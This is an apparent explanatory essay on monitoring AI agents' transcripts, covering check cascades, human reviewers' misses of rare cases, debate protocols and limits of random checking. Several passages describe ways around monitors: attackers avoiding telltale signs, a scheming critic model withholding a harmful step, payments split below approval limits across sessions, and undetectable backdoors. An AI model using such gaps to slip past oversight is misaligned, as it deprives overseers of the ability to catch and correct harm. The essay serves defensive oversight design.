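Suppose a developer has a million transcripts, ten of them harmful. Its cheap check has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. Its costly check also has a recall of 90%, but a false positive rate of only 0.5%. If the two checks make unrelated mistakes, the pile shrinks like this:

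| Stage | Harmful transcripts | Harmless transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10 | 999,990 |
| The cheap check passes on | 9 | About 10,000 |
| The costly check flags | About 8 | About 50 |

Overall recall is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. People have about 58 transcripts to review, slightly more than Anthropic's researchers get through in a week.

The saving in computing is large:

*cost per transcript = cheap check + share passed on × costly check*

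If the cheap check costs 1 unit per transcript and the costly check 100, the cascade costs about 2 million units, split evenly between the two stages. Running the costly check on everything would cost 100 million. It would catch nine harmful transcripts instead of eight, but also send people about 5,000 false alarms. With 2 million units, the developer could instead run the costly check on a random sample of 20,000 transcripts, which would catch 0.18 harmful ones on average.

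### Which transcripts deserve an alarm?

Every alarm uses up some of the next stage's time, so each check can raise only a limited number. To choose which transcripts to flag, the developer can rank them by likelihood ratio, which is how often a transcript's evidence appears in harmful transcripts divided by how often it appears in harmless ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), flagging the transcripts with the highest ratios gives the highest recall of any rule with the same false positive rate.

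In this invented example, each transcript belongs to one group:

| What the agent did | Share of harmful transcripts | Share of harmless transcripts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off a log | 20% | 0.1% | 200 |
| Opened a password file | 30% | 0.9% | 33 |
| Worked for more than eight hours | 40% | 20% | 2 |
| None of these | 10% | 79% | 0.13 |

If the developer can tolerate a false positive rate of 1%, it should flag the first two groups, which gives a recall of 50%. Long sessions are the largest group among harmful transcripts, but they are also common among harmless ones. If the developer used the same 1% on long sessions instead, it could flag only one in twenty of them, for a recall of 2%.

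The proof works by swapping. If a rule flags some long sessions and leaves some password cases unflagged, the developer can raise recall without changing the number of false alarms by flagging more password cases and fewer long sessions. No swap can improve a rule that already flags the cases with the highest ratios.

When checks run in a cascade and their mistakes are unrelated, their likelihood ratios multiply. In the million-transcript example, a flag from the cheap check is 90 times as likely for a harmful transcript as for a harmless one (0.90/0.01), and a flag from the costly check is 180 times as likely, so getting both flags is 16,200 times as likely. The odds of harm start at about 1 to 100,000 and rise to about 0.16 to 1 after both flags, which matches the 8 harmful and 50 harmless transcripts that reach people.

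*Combining Cost Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety* uses the lemma to decide, within a limited budget, which monitors to run and when to intervene. In a code-review test, this method more than doubled recall compared with a simple baseline.

Developers have seen few real cases of serious harm, so they have to estimate the first column of such a table largely from synthetic attacks. An adversary that knows which signs have high ratios will also try not to show them.

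### What the cheap check clears

In the example, the cheap check clears about 990,000 transcripts. One of them is harmful, and it won't reach the later stages. If the developer audits 1,000 cleared transcripts at random, the audit has about a one in a thousand chance of including it.

Random audits are much better at finding common failures than rare ones. Suppose a new kind of agent writes its records in a format the cheap check can't interpret, and as a result 0.5% of the cleared transcripts contain a violation. A random audit of 1,000 cleared transcripts would include at least one with a violation more than 99% of the time. If the audit finds none, a failure this common is very unlikely, but the result doesn't rule out a much rarer one.

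The developer can look for the rare missed transcript by auditing where it is more likely to be. If there is a 50% chance that it is among the 1% of cleared transcripts with the highest suspicion scores, 1,000 audits there would include it about 5% of the time. Auditing transcripts that the costly check cleared is more likely to find a harmful one. There are about 10,000 of these, with 0.9 harmful ones on average, so 1,000 audits would have roughly a 9% chance of including one. But the developer learns nothing about the cheap check from these audits. To measure its recall, the developer has to plant known harmful transcripts and count how many the cheap check clears.

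*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a similar choice for the US food assistance programme. Reviewers either checked only the cases an AI system had flagged or also did some ordinary review of the others. When the AI detected 60% of detectable errors, reviewing only its flags brought 17 jurisdictions to their target, and the combined approach brought 25. With perfect detection, the numbers rose to 21 and 27. Adding ordinary review therefore helped more than perfecting the detector. But payment errors are far more common than harmful transcripts in the example, so ordinary review has much more to find.

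### When the checks share mistakes

The 81% in the example holds only if the two checks' mistakes are unrelated. If both checks missed the same harmful transcripts, the costly check would miss no additional ones, and the cascade would catch 90%.

That is less reassuring than it sounds, because shared mistakes usually come from a kind of harm that is hard for both checks. Suppose each check catches every case of one kind of harm and 80% of another, and the two kinds are equally common. Each check then has an average recall of 90%, and the cascade's average is 82%, close to the 81% that multiplication predicts. But if an adversary chose only the harder kind, the cascade's recall would be 64%.

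Shared mistakes matter most when a developer relies on one check to catch what another missed. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of harmful transcripts, both read everything, and either can raise the alarm. Together they would miss 1% if their mistakes were unrelated, but 10% if they always missed the same transcripts, in which case the second check would add nothing. Auditing cleared transcripts with the costly check likewise won't find the harmful ones that both checks miss.

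False alarms can overlap too. If the costly check in the example read every harmless transcript, it would wrongly flag about 5,000. Only 50 of these reached people in the calculation, on the assumption that the cheap check also flags just 1% of them. The overlap could be larger, because a harmless session that looks suspicious enough to trigger one check may well trigger the other. If it were 20%, people would receive 1,000 false alarms. A developer should therefore measure the costly check's false positive rate on transcripts that the cheap check has already flagged.

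### Cascades in use

#### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic uses a cascade to stop people from getting dangerous information out of Claude, such as help with biological weapons. The cascade replaced Anthropic's first system, which had separate classifiers for users' messages and Claude's answers. According to Anthropic, the first system added 23.7% to computing costs, compared with about 1% for the cascade, and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

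*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company got there. The company first had one classifier read each answer together with the user's message, which worked better but took 50% more compute. It then put a smaller classifier, which uses about a third as much compute, in front of that one and passed on only about 10% of traffic. Together, the two use about 0.43 (1/3 + 0.1) of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything, and the smaller one accounts for 77% of that.

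The final system replaces the small classifier with a probe, a small formula trained to recognise signs of harm in the activations, which are long lists of numbers a language model produces as it processes text. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one open model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate model. If the probe sends 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, the computation required falls from 0.43 to about 0.055, which agrees with the eightfold reduction they report.

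| System | Computing cost, relative to the previous generation | Real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per 100,000 test attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% | 1.9 |
| One classifier reading both sides | 150% | 0.038% | 0.9 |
| Two classifiers in a cascade | 28% | 0.036% | 0.9 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.5 |

The first stage can raise many false alarms because an exchange it flags goes to the second stage instead of being refused. For those exchanges, the system combines the scores of the probe and the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that combining a probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers, apparently because the errors of a probe and a classifier are less correlated.

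The saving in computing is better established than the improvement in security. The last figure in the table comes from a single weakness that testers found in about 198,000 attempts. At the two-classifier cascade's rate, they would have expected to find 1.7, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The system guards against people who ask for dangerous information, and an agent that sabotages its work through a series of ordinary-looking actions could be much harder for a probe to recognise.

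#### Google DeepMind's probes

Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) also tested a cascade with two thresholds. The cascade clears a request if the probe's score is low, flags it if the score is high, and sends it to a language model only if the score falls in between. This saves money on both obvious attacks and obviously harmless requests, because the language model would rarely change the decision on either.

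In these tests, the best cascades sent less than 10% of requests to the language model and had a lower error than either the probe or the model alone. One of them, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every request. But the margins of error were wide, and the error measure weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The probes are in use, but the cascade has only been tested.

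A cheap check can also miss a type of attack that a costly one usually catches. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole text missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts, while Flash missed 6%. In a cascade, the probe would not have passed most of those attacks on to Flash. Kramár and colleagues cut the probe's misses to 3% by scoring short stretches of text and keeping the highest score. None of their methods came close to stopping attackers who adapt to the defence.

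#### Checking agents' actions

Anthropic also uses a cascade to approve or block its coding agent's actions. According to Anthropic, a fast filter first gives a one-token verdict, and the classifier reasons at length only if that verdict is to block. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's messages, so the agent can't talk it into approving an action. The monitor that accepted Mythos 5's reasoning about a simulation didn't have this protection.

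BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* gives Anthropic's test results. The whole cascade wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real requests. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 actions in which an agent went further than the user wanted. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate for the last group could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

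Not every developer economises in this way. OpenAI monitors all tool use by its Astra model in products for outside users and acknowledges that this takes significant computing power, according to *Exstill* (2026), a processor design paper that reviews how companies screen traffic.

### People miss what they rarely see

The last stage of a cascade is usually a person, and people are much worse at finding things when they are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

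The effect may be even stronger for extremely rare targets. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs analysed about 200 million rounds of a phone game in which players look for forbidden items in X-rays of luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of the rare items may simply have been harder to see.

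Experts doing their real jobs show a similar pattern. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 images in a single session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings unavoidably differed in more than the share of cancers. But radiologists would probably try harder when they believe a patient's health depends on it, so lack of motivation is unlikely to explain why they missed more during normal screening.

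No radiologist reported recognising a planted image during normal work, so the same method could suit the tests of human reviewers that Pistillo and colleagues propose.

#### Why it happens

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other things didn't measurably change. In monitoring terms, they had raised their threshold, so they also tend to give fewer false alarms.

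The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept reminding them how rare targets were. Laboratory studies that give instant feedback may therefore overstate the problem for jobs without such feedback. The combined estimate may also be too high because smaller studies reported larger effects, a common sign that weak results went unpublished. Expertise did not reliably reduce the shift.

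In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed most misses to their thoughts drifting away from the search. If they are right, shorter shifts might prevent misses that a lower threshold wouldn't.

#### What reduces it

Most simple remedies for people's tendency to miss rare targets have failed. Researchers have tried showing people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at, filming them and making them wait before answering, but none of these eliminated the problem. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only approach that helped in one series of seven experiments was a burst of images with many targets and immediate feedback, and it also raised false alarms.

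Planting known targets throughout the work seems more practical. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched 250 displays, 10% of which contained a target. Adding 50 planted targets with feedback helped the students find more of the real ones without noticeably increasing false alarms. Later experiments suggested that the benefit came mainly from making targets seem more common, and that it was largely confined to targets resembling the planted ones. A developer that planted only leaked passwords might therefore improve its reviewers' ability to spot only leaked passwords.

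Planted cases also take time. If ten of a team's 50 weekly reviews are planted, it has a fifth less time for real flags.

Having two people review each case has produced mixed results and doubles the cost. Some misses also recur because of the item itself. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports that people who searched the same displays twice missed the same type of target both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected by chance. The recalls of two human readers, like those of two monitors, therefore can't be combined as if they were independent. Still, double reading is hard to beat. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planting known cases didn't improve detection over having two people read each image.

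#### Does the effect carry over to transcripts?

The percentages from image searches are a poor guide to how much a transcript reviewer will miss, because finding a shape or a tumour in an image is very different from judging whether an agent's actions were justified. The reviewer may also spend an hour on one transcript, and usually starts from a monitor's explanation of what looked wrong.

The most relevant evidence comes from people supervising coding agents. According to Hyrax, a software site, testers in an Anthropic test blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more approval requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* confirms that the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline among people could reflect fatigue, a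 growing expectation that commands are safe, or both. Specialists who investigate a few dozen flags a week should do considerably better than these testers, who were approving one command after another while trying to get work done.

More careful reading may not be enough, though. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) had 36 people oversee a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty work without any visible error. They often missed the faults while feeling very confident, and some saw evidence of a fault but misinterpreted it. Better presentation can also create false confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it didn't make them meaningfully more accurate.

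AI reviewers can behave similarly if told that errors are rare. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check financial summaries, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true error rate, no wrong figures got through. When it gave the rate as 3%, the model checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the summaries went out with a wrong figure. The prompt also put a price on checking, and at a 3% error rate a full check wasn't worth that price, so the model was largely following its instructions. Adding a warning that the stated rate was unverified barely helped. A developer that tells its monitor how rare sabotage is might get the same result.

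A cascade raises the share of harmful transcripts among those that people review. In the million-transcript example, only one transcript in 100,000 is harmful, but about one in seven of those that reach people is. If the checks wrongly flagged many of the same transcripts, and 1,000 false alarms reached people, fewer than one in a hundred of the transcripts they reviewed would be harmful. Cutting false alarms may therefore improve reviewers' recall, by making harmful transcripts less rare in what they read, as well as save them time.

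### Where extra money helps most

The best use of extra money depends on which stage loses the most harm. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the people at the end of the cascade recognise 70% of the harmful transcripts they receive, the radiologists' rate in normal work, and that better working methods could raise this to 88%, their rate in the study session. The table compares that with improving either check:

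| Change | Harmful transcripts caught, out of 10 | False alarms for people | Computing units |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | 50 | 2 million |
| Cheap check passes on more (recall 95%, false positives 3%) | 6.0 | 150 | 4 million |
| Costly check improves (recall 95%) at twice the price | 6.0 | 50 | 3 million |
| People recognise 88% | 7.1 | 50 | 2 million |

Improving either check raises detection by the same amount, but loosening the cheap one uses more computing and triples the false alarms. Helping reviewers recognise more harmful transcripts raises detection about five times as much, though the table leaves out the cost of planted cases, training or extra staff. If reviewers already recognised 95%, making them perfect would catch only another 0.4 harmful transcripts, about as many as improving one of the checks. A developer that has never tested its reviewers can't know how much it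 would gain by improving their recognition.

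## Can checking a small part ever vouch for the whole?

A few random checks can give good evidence that a large piece of work is correct if any mistake in it would show up in many places. Some calculations have this property, and a computer can rewrite a formal proof so that it does too. An AI agent's transcript normally doesn't, because a harmful action may take up a single line and leave no trace anywhere else.

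### Checking a multiplication

A matrix is a grid of numbers. To multiply two matrices, a computer combines each row of the first with each column of the second, multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. Suppose someone claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, where:

- *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4)
- *B* has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 2)
- *C* has the rows (4, 4) and (10, 9)

The last entry of *C* is wrong and should be 8. In 1977, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to catch such errors without computing *A* × *B*. The checker picks a random list *r* of 0s and 1s, multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares this with *C* × *r*. If *C* is correct, the two always match. Here there are four possible lists:

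| *r* | *A* × (*B* × *r*) | *C* × *r* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error passes |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | Error passes |
| (0, 1) | (4, 8) | (4, 9) | Error caught |
| (1, 1) | (8, 18) | (8, 19) | Error caught |

For matrices of any size, a wrong answer passes at most half the time. If an entry is wrong, the possible lists can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in the position for that entry's column. Changing that position from 0 to 1 shifts the gap between the two sides by the size of the error, so at most one list in each pair can make the two sides match. The chance that a wrong answer passes 20 independent tests is at most (½)^20, or less than one in a million.

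Each test takes about *n*² operations for matrices with *n* rows and columns. Computing the product takes about *n*^2.25 even with the fastest possible method, according to an AI-generated proof that OpenAI released in November 2026, described in Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Checking therefore takes less work relative to computing the product as the matrices grow. The difference is larger with the ordinary method, which needs *n*³ multiplications. If *n* is 10,000, the ordinary method needs a trillion multiplications and 20 tests need about six billion.

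Sampling would do far worse here. If one of the 100 million entries in *C* were wrong, recomputing 20 random entries would have a one in five million chance of finding it. Freivalds' test avoids redoing the multiplication but still reads all of *C*. It mixes the columns together at random, so half of all possible tests would catch a single wrong entry. The checker must also keep the lists secret until the claimant has committed to an answer. Someone who knew that the only test would use (1, 0) could put an error in the second column without being caught.

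### Rewriting a proof so that errors spread

A probabilistically checkable proof lets the checker skip most of the reading too. In *How NP Got a New Definition*, Arora imagines a mathematician with a proof several thousand pages long. A computer can rewrite it, without making it much longer, so that a checker needs to read only a few randomly chosen bits (0s and 1s). A correct proof always passes, and if the checker reads 300 bits, a false one passes with a probability of about 10^−30.

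The rewriting relies on techniques similar to error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message. One simple code considers every possible selection of the message's bits and records whether the number of 1s in it is odd (1) or even (0). The table shows the codes for the messages 101 and 100:

| Bits selected | None | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 1st and 2nd | 1st and 3rd | 2nd and 3rd | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
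| Code for 101 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Code for 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The messages differ in one place out of three, but their encodings differ in four out of eight. Under this code, the encodings of any two different messages differ in exactly half their places, however long the messages are.

A dishonest claimant might submit a string that isn't a proper code for anything. To test for this, the checker looks up the entries for two random selections of bits, and for a third selection made of the bits that are in one of the two but not both. In a proper code, the third entry is 0 if the first two are equal and 1 if they differ. If a string differs from every proper code in 10% of its places, it fails this test at least 5% of the time, so repeated tests will soon expose it. This code becomes impractically long, with more than a billion places for a 30-bit message,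 so efficient proofs also use more compact codes.

Ordinary code and transcripts don't spread their errors in this way. Arora calls the record of a computation "a very non-robust object", because changing a single bit can make it incorrect. Similarly, one altered line can open a security hole in a program even if every other line is correct. Sudan (2009) explains in *Probabilistically checkable proofs* that random checks can reveal errors in a proof only if its format is carefully chosen.

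Asking agents to submit their work in a redundant format wouldn't solve the problem, because the method can only verify a claim that someone has stated formally. "This program produced this output" is such a claim, and *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) notes that short cryptographic proofs of this kind of claim are already widely used. But whether a code change is harmless is partly a matter of human judgement. According to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the guarantee fails if a claim depends on judgements that the checker can ask for but can't express as a formula.

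### Having a second model find the error

Debate is meant to keep some of this efficiency when the answer depends on human judgement. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to train and supervise AI systems. One model defends an answer and another attacks it. They narrow their disagreement until a much less capable judge can settle it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large code change. The critic claims one function returns a wrong value. The defender traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a single step, which relies on an outside software library. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. The judge then only has to check which version the company uses.

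In theory, the judge needs to read very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a calculation made up of simple steps with two inputs each. The defender writes down the result of every step, and the critic points to one that is wrong. If there are about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step the critic chose, and three more to check its result against its two inputs. In general, the number of bits is:

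*log₂(number of steps) + 3*

This assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate drops that assumption. An honest debater needs only slightly more computing power than the task itself requires, and can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the task.

The number of human ratings needed can be large even when it stays fixed. One version of the method allows for disagreement between people by having the defender predict how many would agree with each judgement. For example, a model reviewing research on caffeine and learning might predict that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in a certain study. If the critic disputes this prediction, human raters settle the dispute. With the constants in the paper, that would take about 20 million ratings,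 even if errors in the judgements were not magnified in the final answer. The paper's aim was to establish what is possible in principle, and a practical version could use a much rougher estimate.

The guarantee also requires the defender to write out a complete argument that people could check given enough time. Both debaters must be able to predict human judgements accurately.

#### When neither model can find the flaw

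Writing out every step may be impractical for a very long task. The defender can instead break a claim into a few subclaims and expand only the one the critic disputes. However, a dishonest defender can then make an obfuscated argument, in which both models can detect that there is a flaw but neither can locate it.

Suppose a defender claims that a very large number is prime, when it is really the product of two large secret primes. The defender divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. A quick test shows the critic that the number isn't prime, so at least one of the ten claims must be false. But to find out which, the critic would have to factor the number, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. Similar arguments also came up when people debated physics questions.

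Prover-estimator debate deals with this by having the critic, now called the estimator, give a probability for each subclaim instead of choosing one to attack. The defender earns points by picking a subclaim whose probability is wrong and predicting whether it is too high or too low. If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The defender will probably pick a true one, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the same thing happens in the next round, the error is at most one percentage point, and the defender earns very little.

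But the estimator can also defeat correct arguments that depend on many delicate subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantee a win for an honest defender only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities have little effect on the conclusion. They guarantee that dishonest defenders lose on average across many questions, but not that they lose on every one. The computation the estimator needs also grows about eightfold with each additional subclaim, so each claim has to break down into only a few. In July 2026, the researchers corrected the main theorem, which had used a faulty definition of stability.

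#### Robust and fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improves on this with a method that works for each question. Suppose a defender argues that most published papers support a claim, and says that two-thirds do. If no more than half do, the defender must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, which is at least a quarter of those reported as supportive. A critic who checks one of these supposedly supportive papers at random therefore has at least a one in four chance of finding a false report.

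If the defender says that only 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single false report would overturn the majority, and the critic might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, the critic can win just by showing that an argument is this fragile.

For a robust argument, the critic picks a subclaim at random, the defender breaks it down further, and they repeat this until a person judges the last subclaim. If each pick has a one in four chance of landing on a false subclaim, a debate with five levels exposes a false claim with a probability of at least 1 in 1,024. Running about 3,070 debates, each ending in a single human judgement, would raise that probability to 95%. If every claim had 99 subclaims, judging every subclaim at the bottom level would take about 9.5 billion judgements.

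Unfortunately, the claim that matters most in monitoring, "Nothing in this session was harmful", is fragile because a single harmful step makes it false. If only one of 1,000 steps is harmful, a critic who picks a step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it, the same as ordinary sampling. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better if it learns about human judgement only by asking for individual judgements.

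Debate could therefore help with monitoring mainly when the critic can find the harmful step, so that the judge doesn't have to read the rest. The critic would need to be about as capable as the agent, and it would need to report the step. Chen and colleagues question whether it is realistic to assume that the two models are equally capable and that one of them is truthful. A critic that is a copy of a scheming agent has an incentive not to report the step.

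Chen, Kalai and Xi's own method needs only one untrusted model, but it also works best for robust results. Suppose a result would stay the same even if up to 1% of the judgements behind it were wrong. The result can then be wrong only if more than 1% of the judgements are wrong, and 300 random checks would find at least one of those about 95% of the time. The model has to commit to its answers first, so that it can't change them after learning which ones will be checked. To make a result more robust, a developer could put each question to several people and use the majority answer. This would protect against occasional mistakes by reviewers, but a session with one harmful step would still be harmful.

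#### Does debate work in practice?

Experiments suggest that debate helps people more reliably than it helps weak AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people who were less confident beforehand benefited more. Weaker language models showed no comparable gain in most settings, with effects ranging from significant improvement to lower accuracy. This difference matters because people's time is the scarcest part of an inspection budget.

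*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability. But the success rate in every game fell as the supervised system became stronger.

According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production. The closest example may be one that Li, Xun and colleagues mention from large-scale mathematics training, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises that criticism.

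### Models with undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that testing a model on a sample of inputs can't rule out deliberate sabotage. This is one reason to monitor the model's work as well. A dishonest trainer can build a backdoor into a classifier that lets anyone who knows the secret change its output by slightly altering the input. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a tester with realistic computing power who can only run the model won't find an input on which it behaves differently from a clean model. For some simple kinds of model, such a tester can't detect the backdoor even with full access to the model's internals and training data.

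The theorem means that a clean record in testing, however long, can't prove that nobody has tampered with a model. Monitoring in use could still detect such a backdoor, because the model has to behave differently when someone triggers it, though light sampling would probably miss a single use. The theorem doesn't imply that ordinary training produces these backdoors, and the result about full access doesn't cover today's large language models.

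### Steps that are harmful only in combination

A monitor can check every step and still miss harm that no single step contains. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that has to summarise customer feedback and share it with a team. The assistant searches the customer records, reads emails containing personal details, saves them to a working file and sends an email through an outside service. Each step looks reasonable, but the email includes the raw customer data.

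The monitor keeps a running record of the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. It uses earlier runs to estimate how likely an agent in that state is to commit a violation within the next few steps. In communication tasks, an agent that had reached even a "mild" level of risk had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance was below 5% at every risk level.

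Dhodapkar and Pishori had Claude Sonnet carry out 40 simulated tasks a total of 357 times, and tested monitors on 72 of the runs:

| Monitor | Violations caught | Harmless runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 45% | 56% |
| AI judge, one step at a time | 53% | 38% |
| AI judge, with the last three steps | 58% | 47% |
| Running record | 95% | 12% |

Giving the judge three earlier steps mostly made it flag more often, much as longer windows did in Han and colleagues' experiment. The running record did far better, but the comparison favours it because most of the violation labels came from the same kind of rules that the monitor used. Those rules couldn't take an email's content into account, so an agent that had removed the personal details could still count as a violator.

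The type of task may also explain most of the result. Violations occurred in all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but in only 6 of the other 157. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run would have caught 97% of the violations across all 357 runs and wrongly flagged 12% of the harmless ones. Still, the running record gave warning an average of 3.7 steps in advance, which could help a developer block the harm. A fairer test would use tasks of the same type, only some of which end in a violation.

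### Violations that show only across sessions

Harm can also be spread over several sessions. Suppose a company requires approval for payments above $10,000, and an agent makes ten payments of $9,000 to the same supplier in ten separate sessions. Each payment is below the limit, so even a perfect monitor that reads all ten sessions one at a time may have no reason to flag any of them. The accuracy bound for a single transcript also applies here, and the monitor can exceed it only by comparing sessions.

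Sampling makes comparison much harder, because the monitor has to select several of the related sessions. The table shows the chance that it reads enough of the ten to notice the pattern:

| Sampling rate | One session is enough | Any two are needed | Any three are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 94% | 76% | 47% |
| 5% | 40% | 9% | 1% |

The developer could instead pick 5% of suppliers at random and read every session that involves them. This would give a 5% chance of reading all ten sessions. If the pattern takes three sessions to notice, that is better than the 1% chance of catching it by sampling individual sessions, but if one session is enough, it is much worse than the 40% chance.

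An option that needs less compute is to extract a few facts from every session, such as who received a payment and how much, and have a simple program add them up. The program would find the ten payments without a language model having to read any transcript in full. But this only works for patterns the developer has thought of. Comparing every session with every other isn't realistic, since a million sessions make about 500 billion pairs.

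Anthropic has caught several attacks on customers' accounts only by looking across many requests, so such comparisons can work. But a developer has to decide which sessions to compare. If ten different agents had made the ten payments, grouping sessions by supplier would reveal them, but grouping by agent would not.
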